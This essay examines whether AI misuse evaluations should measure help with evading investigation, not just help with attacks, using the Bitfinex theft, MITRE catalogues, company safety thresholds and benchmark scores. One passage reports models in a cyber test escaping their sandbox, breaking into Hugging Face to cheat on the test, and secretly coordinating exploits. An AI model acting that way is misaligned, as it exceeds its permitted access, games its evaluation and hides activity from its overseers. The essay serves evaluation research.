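# Measuring AI help with evading investigation as well as with committing the attack

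## The question and the terms it needs

Misuse evaluations test how far an AI model could help a person do deliberate harm. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them before a model's release. In cybersecurity and fraud, they mostly test whether the model can help with the offence itself, such as by finding a weakness in a network, writing malicious software or composing a convincing lie. But an offender also has to avoid getting caught, and a model that writes code and gives advice might help with that too. Should misuse evaluations measure this help too, and how much would it matter if they did? People in the field use the relevant terms loosely, and a real case helps to define them.

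### One theft and its parts

In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein broke into the network of Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and authorised more than 2,000 fraudulent transactions, which sent 119,754 bitcoin to a wallet he controlled. *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*, a November 2024 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes how he then deleted access credentials and log files from the exchange's network that could have revealed his conduct to the police, and how he and his wife, Heather Morgan, laundered the money. They used accounts in false names, automated transactions, swaps into other cryptocurrencies, services that mix different people's coins, and business accounts that made their banking look legitimate. They also converted some of the money into gold coins.

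The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Arrested for Alleged Conspiracy to Launder $4.5 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency*, published when the couple were arrested in 2022, describes the investigation. Over five years about 25,000 of the coins had left the original wallet, and some of the proceeds had ended up in financial accounts that the couple controlled. More than 94,000 bitcoin remained in the wallet. Agents got warrants to search the couple's online accounts and found files in one of Lichtenstein's that held the wallet's private keys (whoever has the keys can spend the coins). They seized coins then worth over $3.6 billion. The government later seized about $475 million more, according to the IRS's *Bitfinex hacker and wife plead guilty to money laundering conspiracy*. Both defendants pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to launder money, but neither pleaded to a charge for the break-in.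 Lichtenstein received a sentence of 60 months.

This example involves several activities, and a person could be good at one and bad at another. The intrusion is the attack. Deleting the logs is *anti-forensics*, which means destroying, altering or hiding the traces an investigator would examine. Using false names is part of *operational security*, the habits people use to keep their identity and activity from being discovered. Moving the coins around is *laundering*, which means disguising where criminal money came from so that the criminal can spend it.

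*Detection* means noticing that an offence is under way or has happened, and *attribution* means establishing who was responsible. Attribution can be more or less specific. An analyst may be confident that a certain hacking group carried out an intrusion, or that a certain state ordered it, without being able to name anyone a court could try. The deleted Bitfinex logs mattered mainly for attribution, because the exchange would have noticed the loss of 119,754 bitcoin without them.

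*Deterrence* is the reduction in offending that comes from fear of capture and punishment. It works on people unconnected to the case at hand. When Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said the arrests showed that cryptocurrency "is not a safe haven for criminals", she was presumably addressing anyone thinking of trying the same thing. Help with evasion could therefore leave an offender free to offend again, and it could also embolden people whom the risk of capture had deterred.

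### Uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model that answers a dangerous question may provide no uplift, because the user might have found the same answer with a web search. They complain that in red-teaming, testers try to coax harmful output from a model but usually stop once they get it, and rarely ask what the same person could have done without the model.

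Some companies have written the comparison into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which sets its danger threshold for cyberattacks at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The baseline also depends on who is asking. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder that already has some rungs, with AI adding more. A professional money launderer and a teenager with a stolen password would get very different amounts of help from the same answer. The guide recommends that evaluators look for changes in concealment, as well as in speed, scale and reliability.

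The term "uplift" is still used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a paper from the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, that AISI reserves the word for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means improvement from one model version to the next. Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. *Attack uplift* is how much AI adds to a person's ability to commit an offence, compared with the tools they already had. *Evasion uplift* is how much AI adds to their ability to avoid identification, tracing or conviction, against the same baseline. That baseline includes privacy software, laundering services and advice on staying anonymous, all of which are older than chatbots.

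Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as a ratio, *U*, of performance with AI to performance without it. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 5 means the person did five times as well. The ratio is infinite if the person could not have done the task at all without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues say such a result calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

The ratio can be carried over to a whole crime. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that an offender who has succeeded then gets away with it. The chance of both is *p* × *q*. If AI raises these chances to *p*′ and *q*′, the overall uplift is

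(*p*′ / *p*) × (*q*′ / *q*),

or attack uplift multiplied by evasion uplift. An evaluator who tests only the attack learns the first factor. Treating that as the whole answer amounts to assuming that the second factor equals 1.

A study of evasion that reported only *U*, however, could badly understate its own result. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 95 of every 100 successful offenders would escape capture without AI, and 99 would with it. The ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, which suggests almost no effect. But the number caught has fallen fivefold, from five to one, and this is the change that matters for deterrence, because would-be offenders worry about the risk of capture. The infinity flag would also rarely go up, since even a careless offender sometimes goes free.

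### Three outcomes that go by the name of evasion

In writing about cybersecurity, "evasion" usually means that a malicious program runs without a security product raising an alarm, because the product classifies it as ordinary activity. This failure of detection happens inside the victim's network, often within minutes or hours.

The word can also mean that a crime is known but investigators cannot say who did it. Or they have identified a suspect, but the evidence will not support a conviction, the suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them, or the money is where no court can reach it.

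Offenders differ in which of these outcomes they need. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, records that a group known as ShinyHunters has phoned, texted and emailed employees of the organisations it robbed, demanding bitcoin within 72 hours. By that point the group no longer needs the theft to go undetected, but it badly needs to stay anonymous. A government spy is closer to the opposite case. Discovery may ruin the operation, while an indictment in a foreign court may do little more than limit where the spy can travel.

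Lichtenstein achieved only the middle outcome, and only for a time. The theft was obvious, agents did not arrest him for more than five years, and once they had the keys, they could build a case against him and recover most of the coins.

The distinction matters for testing because one outcome is easier to measure than the other. A computer can log whether an alarm went off, but whether a detective would have found the culprit eighteen months later depends on the detective, the records that banks and internet companies kept, and what else the culprit did in the meantime. A model could also be very good at helping its user get past security software but useless at helping them avoid being identified, or the reverse.

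### Where the standard catalogues put hiding

Evaluators of cyber misuse describe attacks in two ways that they took from defenders. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds on both.

The older idea is the *attack chain*, a standard list of the stages of a cyberattack. The version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven:

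1. reconnaissance
2. weaponization (preparing the malicious software)
3. delivery
4. exploitation
5. installation
6. command and control (communicating with the compromised machines)
7. actions on objectives

Defenders like the list because it shows them where they can interrupt an attack. It has no separate stage for hiding, and it ends when the attackers achieve their goal. For the Bitfinex theft, that would be the day in 2016 when the coins moved, before any of the laundering.

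ATT&CK, the catalogue that includes the entry on financial theft, is much more detailed. MITRE, an American non-profit, compiles it from observed attacks and sorts the material into tactics, which are an attacker's reasons for acting, and techniques, which are the methods used. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version is the twentieth, dated October 13, 2026. Its main part, on attacks against organisations' computer systems, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The tactics run from Reconnaissance to Impact, which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying the victim's systems and data.

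Two of the fifteen tactics are about hiding. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that they were a single tactic, Defense Evasion, until April 2026. MITRE's *Stealth* describes the first as techniques that "reduce the likelihood of detection" by blending in with legitimate activity or giving off fewer signals, while leaving the defences intact. The second, Defense Impairment, is defined as degrading or disabling the security controls and monitoring themselves. Both definitions concern what a network's defenders can see. Some techniques under other tactics, such as routing traffic through intermediate machines, may also protect an attacker's identity, but none of the fifteen tactics has the stated goal of keeping that identity hidden.

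No tactic covers laundering. The closest entry is financial theft, listed under Impact, which is about taking money through means such as extortion, fraudulent emails and bank hacking. It mentions laundering once, in an example about the group Kimsuky, which stole and laundered cryptocurrency to fund its own operations. The entry's detection advice focuses on monitoring the victim's payment software, email and servers.

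MITRE has partly filled this gap with a separate catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework, introduced in April 2026. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that ATT&CK lacked the behaviours fraudsters use to prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value. Two of the framework's seven tactics are new. Positioning covers preparation after the fraudster has got in, and Monetization covers turning stolen assets into usable money. The fuller account, *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), says that under Monetization fraudsters also "attempt to obscure the transaction trail", so the framework covers some laundering. But it includes only techniques whose effects the institution can see during the incident, and in this first release the institution is a bank. A bank will usually have lost sight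 of money that has left it, passed through three other companies and been turned into gold coins.

These omissions are reasonable, because MITRE's catalogues are for people who defend networks and accounts, not for criminal investigators. (Users have noticed other omissions. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) objects that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack by itself.) Still, a test designer who works through the list of tactics will find plenty about evading detection and very little about what happens after the attacker leaves.

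### The kinds of test

One of the three common kinds of test in cyber misuse evaluation is the *capture-the-flag* task, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, but each tests a skill in isolation.

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which evaluators can safely let a model try a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range where the attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The ranges in these tests had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert.

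A *human uplift study* is the only one of the three that measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups with or without access to AI, then compare how the groups do. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything. The tasks are stand-ins because researchers can't ask volunteers to commit real crimes.

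Recruiting enough people is the largest burden in such a study, and the results can still be inconclusive. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one for AISI with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, using models that are now well behind the best. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but the estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which all belong to the attack side of the Bitfinex story.

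## Three views of what misuse tests should measure

Whether misuse tests should measure how much AI helps offenders evade investigation depends on what offenders are like, and people picture them differently. Someone who thinks would-be criminals weigh the risk of capture will say that tests should also measure help with evasion, because it could raise crime even if attacks got no easier. Someone thinking of state hackers will say that tests are right to focus on the attack. Others expect AI to expose the criminals who use it more than it hides them. Nobody seems to have set out any of these views in full, so a reader has to piece each one together from arguments that researchers and companies made for other purposes.

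### The case that tests stop too early

Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) of Google DeepMind come closest to stating this view in print. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, they complain that existing tests often overlook evasion (attackers hiding their presence) and persistence (keeping access to a system for a long time). They think AI could be particularly effective at both. They drew up seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages where AI could most change the cost of an attack. If evasion is one of the bottlenecks, a test that skips it could miss what holds attackers back.

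Under the CSIS guide's definition, a model that substantially improved only concealment could still count as significantly dangerous. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) also includes the likelihood of detection in its rating of a request's risk. Defenders will probably notice actions at the bottom of its scale and can easily limit the harm, but they may discover actions near the top only after the damage is significant.

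All of these authors are mainly concerned with whether defenders notice an attack. None of them takes the further step of arguing that help with hiding would embolden people who now fear arrest, but the reasoning is simple enough to write down. Let *p* again be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that an offender who has succeeded gets away with it. Add *G*, the gain from a successful crime, *C*, the cost of trying, and *S*, the punishment expressed as a sum of money. If the offender keeps the gain either way, and risks punishment only after succeeding, the attempt pays on average when

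*p* × *G* − *C* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *S* > 0.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of attempts succeed, the gain is $50,000, trying costs $1,000, and the person regards prison as a $1 million loss. If 95 of every 100 successful offenders escape capture, the expected punishment of $25,000 cancels out the expected gain, and the cost of trying leaves the person $1,000 worse off on average. If 99 escape, the expected punishment drops to $5,000 and the person gains $19,000 on average. The attack is equally hard in both cases, so a test of attack uplift would not detect the change.

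The people most likely to change their minds are those with the most to lose, such as a job, a family or a home in a country that extradites. They don't appear among the 12,000 attempts, which came from people who had already decided to attack. The deterrence argument is therefore hard to check, because a crime that someone decided not to commit leaves no record.

Better hiding could also raise crime among people who never think about prison. If each successful crime carries a 5% chance of capture, an offender commits 20 on average, counting the one that leads to the arrest. If the chance is 1%, the average is 100.

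Both calculations assume that AI would cut the risk of capture fivefold, and this assumption most needs evidence. The deterrence calculation also assumes that offenders have a rough idea of that risk.

### The case for measuring the attack

On the attack-first view, tests should measure how much an AI helps with the step that does the damage, since a later arrest repairs very little of it. For example, a hospital that loses its computers to extortionists has to turn patients away whether or not the police identify the gang.

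OpenAI takes a similar approach in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide which capabilities call for special safeguards. A capability must meet five conditions to get onto the framework's main list of tracked capabilities. There must be a plausible route from it to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The scenario must reach that severity. The outcome must be new, meaning that people could not achieve it with the tools available in about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

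Evasion uplift fits this list poorly. Privacy software and laundering services existed well before 2021, there is no agreed way to measure whether a detective would have solved a case, and a few thousand extra frauds do not amount to a catastrophe in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about meeting legal requirements, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. Help with evasion would do most of its harm across many incidents, each too small to meet that threshold.

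OpenAI, however, counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not deliver it at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of actor. A model might therefore meet the novelty condition if it let a teenager hide as well as a professional.

The next argument is that many of the most damaging attackers already have little reason to fear punishment. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk often comes from a few highly capable actors. Many of these actors work for governments or belong to gangs that a government shelters. For them *S* is close to zero, so reducing their expected punishment further changes nothing. The attack-first side can add that courts punish few cybercriminals in general, so there is little fear of capture for AI help to reduce.

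However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that its members' danger thresholds focus mostly on helping low-skilled people into cybercrime and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. *S* is large for novices who live within reach of the police. The point about state hackers is a good reason to ignore evasion when testing for the harm that states can do, but a much weaker one when the test is about novices.

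### What the companies' thresholds name

A threshold in these policies is a level of capability at which the company must take some action, such as adding safeguards before release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members have converged on two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

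In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July. The Forum's list gives Google DeepMind's threshold.

| Company and document | Cyber misuse thresholds | Mention of hiding in them |
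|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | None |
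| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 1: help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations using known methods. Tiers 2 and 3: close to High and Critical | Operational security guidance is an example in Tier 1; stealthy campaigns and avoiding discovery are examples in Tier 2 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum | Cyber uplift level 1: enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |

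OpenAI's Tier 1 contains the plainest reference to evasion in any of these documents, "operational security guidance extending campaign longevity". OpenAI has evidently considered attackers who want advice on staying undiscovered for longer, but it put that advice in the lowest tier, alongside generic questions about attack methods. Tier 2 mentions hiding only when describing how well the model itself runs a campaign, and no tier covers what happens once investigators start looking for the person behind it.

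The Preparedness Framework includes the words "while remaining undetected" in its entry on nuclear and radiological threats. The definition may mention secrecy because detection could still prevent the harm. Detection could likewise prevent harm from an intruder who spends months inside a power company's network.

Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Forum's list includes an Anthropic cyber threshold that covered "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", but version 3.4 has no such threshold. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

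Meta is the only member on the Forum's list to name fraud, with a threshold for widespread economic damage through scams conducted at scale. No member's threshold mentions laundering. The Forum also lists abilities that developers should check when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold: planning attacks, discovering unknown flaws, writing complex malicious software, gaining wider access within a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The list does not include staying hidden, although the Forum says elsewhere that cyber ranges can test whether an AI agent does this in a realistic network.

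OpenAI and Anthropic both pay more attention to an AI that hides from its developers than to a user who hides from the police. OpenAI has a full set of tiers for loss of control, and the second begins when a model can reliably escape detection across a variety of evaluation methods. It covers users who hide from the police in only one phrase, in its lowest cyber tier. Anthropic's policy covers the risk that models might deceive their overseers or tamper with evidence.

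In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time the company had rated a model that high. Under OpenAI's definition of Critical, the rating depends on finding and exploiting flaws in well-protected systems, or on novel attacks, so how well a model helps its user avoid prosecution does not affect it. OpenAI may change the wording, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

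### Testing for adoption and impact

A capability can look alarming in a test and still change very little because criminals have no use for it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that the field keeps overlooking this. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark score identifies a hazard and gives some indication of how often the model could produce it, but doesn't measure whether offenders would bother to use the model for this purpose or how much harm they would do if they did.

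Lukošiūtė and Swanda would judge adoption by asking whether the AI makes an operation cheaper, lets it reach many more victims, and works for people with little skill. They would also ask whether an offender who uses it is at least as likely as before to get past existing defences. Impact depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

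Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money. Researchers showed early on that language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A non-profit that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a programme that gave away domain names. Losing free domains apparently hurt phishers more than language models had helped them, which suggests that writing the emails had never been the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test that scores a model on fluent, convincing emails measures the wrong skill.

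(These figures are old, and so are the models. Slow adoption would also explain them, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede.)

They see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, subtly altered to make a computer misclassify them. They found more than 7,700 papers on adversarial examples in image classification on Google Scholar, but a striking absence of documented cases of criminals using the mathematical techniques from this research to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, like wearing a mask.

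This argument could count for or against testing evasion. It is a reason to be cautious about building an elaborate test of evasion uplift before anyone has shown that offenders want such help. But it is also a reason to look at what holds offenders back, which for some of them may come after the attack. Lichtenstein moved only about a fifth of the Bitfinex coins in five years, so laundering seems more likely to have been his bottleneck than hacking.

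Lukošiūtė and Swanda's factor for getting past defences covers obstacles such as spam filters. Following the deterrence argument would mean adding the offender's estimate of the risk of arrest. This addition fits the framework easily, because a tool that seems likely to get its user caught will not spread.

On this view, evaluators should assess the risk before they build a test, compare the AI with tools offenders already have, and include economic measures. For example, an evaluator testing help with money laundering could ask whether a model would do the job for less than a professional charges.

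The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will matter. Tracking many of them, arguably including evasion, would then serve as an early warning system. They answer that researchers have limited time and have to set priorities. That is fair, but it is less convincing for quick tests than for slow ones. A few dozen questions about operational security would take little time, whereas a trial with professional investigators could take a year to arrange.

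### Telling privacy advice from help with evasion

A journalist protecting a source, a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband and a fraudster may all want to know what their phones reveal about them. A chatbot that gives all three the same good answer helps the fraudster as well as the two people who deserve help. The attack-first side can reasonably ask what a company should do about a high score on a test of such answers.

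Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of wiping a disk so that nobody can recover its contents. People have good privacy reasons for doing this, but attackers also do it to destroy a victim's data. To test how models handle such requests, they wrote 100 questions based on known attack techniques, each with one version that revealed the bad purpose and a neutral one that a system administrator might type. Three leading models of 2024 went along with 64% to 81% of the requests that revealed the purpose and 90% to 99% of the neutral ones. Only a third to just over half of the answers were correct, though today's models would surely do better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals cannot prevent this sort of misuse, and that refusing more often would frequently be an overreaction.

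Linder and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. Their request asked the model to search an organisation's cloud storage for passwords and keys, copy what it found, and destroy evidence by clearing the recent activity logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with another that differed only in its opening words. The researchers conclude that a company generally cannot infer a user's intention from a request, and should judge its technical substance instead. They would consider, among other properties, how often legitimate users ask for the same thing.

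That criterion suggests that the difficulty varies. Wiping one's own laptop before selling it is ordinary, and so is wanting to browse without being tracked by advertisers. Defenders rarely need to clear the audit logs of a company's servers, and experts in the study expected few legitimate requests for the whole task. Roughly, help with removing traces is easier to recognise when it involves other people's systems than when it involves the user's own devices, where it is hard to tell from privacy advice. Financial requests fall in between, because a person with a small business and several bank accounts may have innocent questions that resemble a launderer's. Offenders can also split a suspicious task into small requests that each look harmless, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem.

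All of this makes it hard to refuse the right requests, but it is less of an obstacle to measurement. Researchers in a human uplift study assign the tasks, so they know what each participant is trying to do. They can compare how well people hide with and without AI, even if no filter could tell those people from ordinary users. The result would still help police plan their work, or help a company decide who should get access to a powerful model. But companies run misuse tests largely to decide on safeguards, so they have less reason to pay for a test when the obvious safeguard would block thousands of innocent people.

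### The case that AI exposes its users

Evasion uplift could also be less than 1, meaning that offenders get away with it less often when they use AI. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot how to cover their tracks leaves a record of the question with the company that runs it. The question may also make them easier to spot. The Frontier Model Forum describes automatic filters that look for signs of malicious intent in users' requests, such as a combination of terms like "undetectable", "backdoor" and "critical infrastructure".

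AI agents that hack on their own may be easy to detect. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. It also reported that models able to work for longer on their own were making brute-force attacks possible, which try one possibility after another until something works. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a summary of the same story, quotes the comment that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". The capture-the-flag score records only whether the model found the flag, so it doesn't measure how easily a defender would catch the attack.

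That comment is now a year old, and events in July 2026 make it look too reassuring. OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS, drawing on one timeline of the affair, reports that weeks earlier models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, and that OpenAI found out after the activity caused an outage. The company patched the flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their channel of communication. Causing an outage is careless, but the outage alerted OpenAI, and a quieter agent might have gone on for longer. No criminal was directing these models, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a careful offender could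 get an agent to hide.

Investigators can use AI too. After the break-in, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, argues that AI can help defenders detect and respond to intrusions, and that they have limited time to strengthen their protections before advanced offensive tools become widely available. Similarly, Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that research on using models to disguise malicious code may also produce better ways of detecting it.

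These examples are mostly about detection. Reconstructing 17,000 events shows a company what an intruder did, but a prosecutor also has to prove who the intruder was, and the evidence for that may be in another country or on the suspect's own computer. AI could make attacks much easier to notice without helping much to identify who carried them out.

The argument from providers' records also doesn't cover offenders who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to prefer such models if they keep up with closed ones, because their safeguards are easier to bypass. They warn that developers would then see less of what criminals do. The offenders who stay on commercial services might disproportionately be careless ones who would have been caught anyway.

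If this view is right, grading a model's advice on hiding would overstate the danger, because getting good advice may also create new records for investigators to find. A proper human uplift study would give investigators everything each group left behind, including the chat logs, and count how many people they identified. For open-weight models, the testers would have to leave out the logs that a provider would have kept.

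### The facts in dispute

It is unclear how much of the attack-first position is a judgement about evasion and how much is a habit inherited from network defence, so it would help to know what current tests cover. If benchmarks and cyber ranges already score models on staying unnoticed, Flynn and colleagues' complaint is partly out of date, and the remaining gap would be in help with anonymity, laundering and destroying evidence after an attack.

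How much AI advice would help offenders also depends on how investigators catch people. It would help most where investigators rely on avoidable mistakes. It would help much less if they usually rely on an accomplice who talks, or on bank and phone company records that the offender cannot tamper with. The Bitfinex case involved both mistakes and outside records, as the couple passed money through their own accounts and stored the wallet's keys online.

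People who want evasion tests and people who think it is enough to test help with the attack disagree mainly about how much deterrence exists. A low rate of punishment does not settle this. If almost nobody goes to prison, the attack-first side can argue that there is little deterrence left to lose. But the remaining risk may still deter cautious people, and a further drop would remove what holds them back. Useful evidence would show whether offending changes when the risk of capture changes, and for which kinds of offender.

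Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach gives a lot of weight to *what offenders use AI for*, since help that nobody asks for is unlikely to do much harm. If criminals mostly want code, translations and persuasive messages, the case for testing evasion is weaker. But nearly all the evidence on this comes from AI companies that caught people misusing their products, and offenders who care about staying hidden have an obvious reason not to seek help from those products.

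## What current tests measure when they measure evasion

Some cybersecurity evaluators have published scores from tests of evasion. Most of these scores measure how well a model gets past security software. None of the tests includes an investigator who tries to work out who carried out the attack.

### Scores for getting past security software

The complaint that testers neglect hiding comes from Google DeepMind's framework for cyber evaluation. Rodriguez and colleagues drew seven kinds of attack from the 12,000 recorded attempts, including phishing, malware and attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker. To find the bottlenecks in each, they combined records of real break-ins with experts' estimates of what each stage had cost in past cases. They then picked 50 matching challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular.

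Each of the 50 was a capture-the-flag task, and the model, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, could issue up to 30 commands. It solved 11. Its success rate was highest in operational security (40%), the skill that the researchers thought other testers had overlooked, followed by malware development (30%), reconnaissance (11.11%) and vulnerability exploitation (6.25%).

These percentages come from very few challenges. If each challenge belonged to only one group, the only counts that fit are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. With those counts, two more failures in operational security would have put it behind malware development. Rodriguez and colleagues also suspect that the operational security tasks suited the model because they depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, which it often got wrong.

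The operational security group had one score for evading discovery, evading attribution and adapting to circumstances, so the 40% doesn't show whether the model could help a person stay anonymous. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the evasion challenges as carrying out operations without detection by security software, and they likewise interpret the result as moderate help for attackers who want to keep their access undetected.

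A year later, evasion had become the weakest area. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports how an OpenAI model from mid-2026 did on 22 short challenges of medium and hard difficulty. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same kind of test on the previous model and defines evasion as avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also by Irregular, adds a later model and gives a second, lower set of scores for Sol.

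| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as listed beside GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Irregular doesn't explain why Sol's scores fell between the two reports, so differences of about five points probably mean little. Evasion scores have stayed flat across three models. From Sol to Astra, the latest step, the average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, and the number of real products the model could break into or misuse as instructed rose from 34 to 86 out of 226 challenges. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. It had perfect scores in the other two subjects, so the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges.

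Whether to count average success or success on at least one attempt depends on the skill. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program can fail fifty times and lose only computing time. Someone trying to slip past a security tool on a victim's network may get only one try, because failing raises the alarm. Average success is therefore the better guide to evasion, and the model's average of 52% is poor. If a network had three obstacles, each as hard as these challenges and independent of the others, the model would get past all of them about one time in seven.

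The two sets of results don't show that models have become worse at hiding, because the tests differ. Google's category included attribution and adaptation, and Irregular's doesn't. Ten of Google's 50 challenges were easy or trivial, whereas Irregular used only medium and hard ones. Google gave the share of challenges solved within 30 commands, and Irregular gives an average over repeated attempts. The challenges are private, so outsiders can't check whether any appear in both sets.

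The gap within Irregular's own results is more informative, but with only 22 challenges spread over three subjects, a few hard ones could be lowering the evasion score. Irregular does seem to think the weakness is real, since it listed operational security among the limitations of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it discussed how far their skills would carry over to real attacks.

### Networks with nobody watching

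Short challenges test hiding in isolation, and a cyber range could in principle test it over a whole attack. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes both as long chains of actions that a model has to carry out in order. The score is the number of steps the model completes, regardless of how many alerts it sets off.

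In April, AISI acknowledged that because its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished both ranges, but it calls the simulated networks "undefended". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the middle of the year, includes the same caveat.

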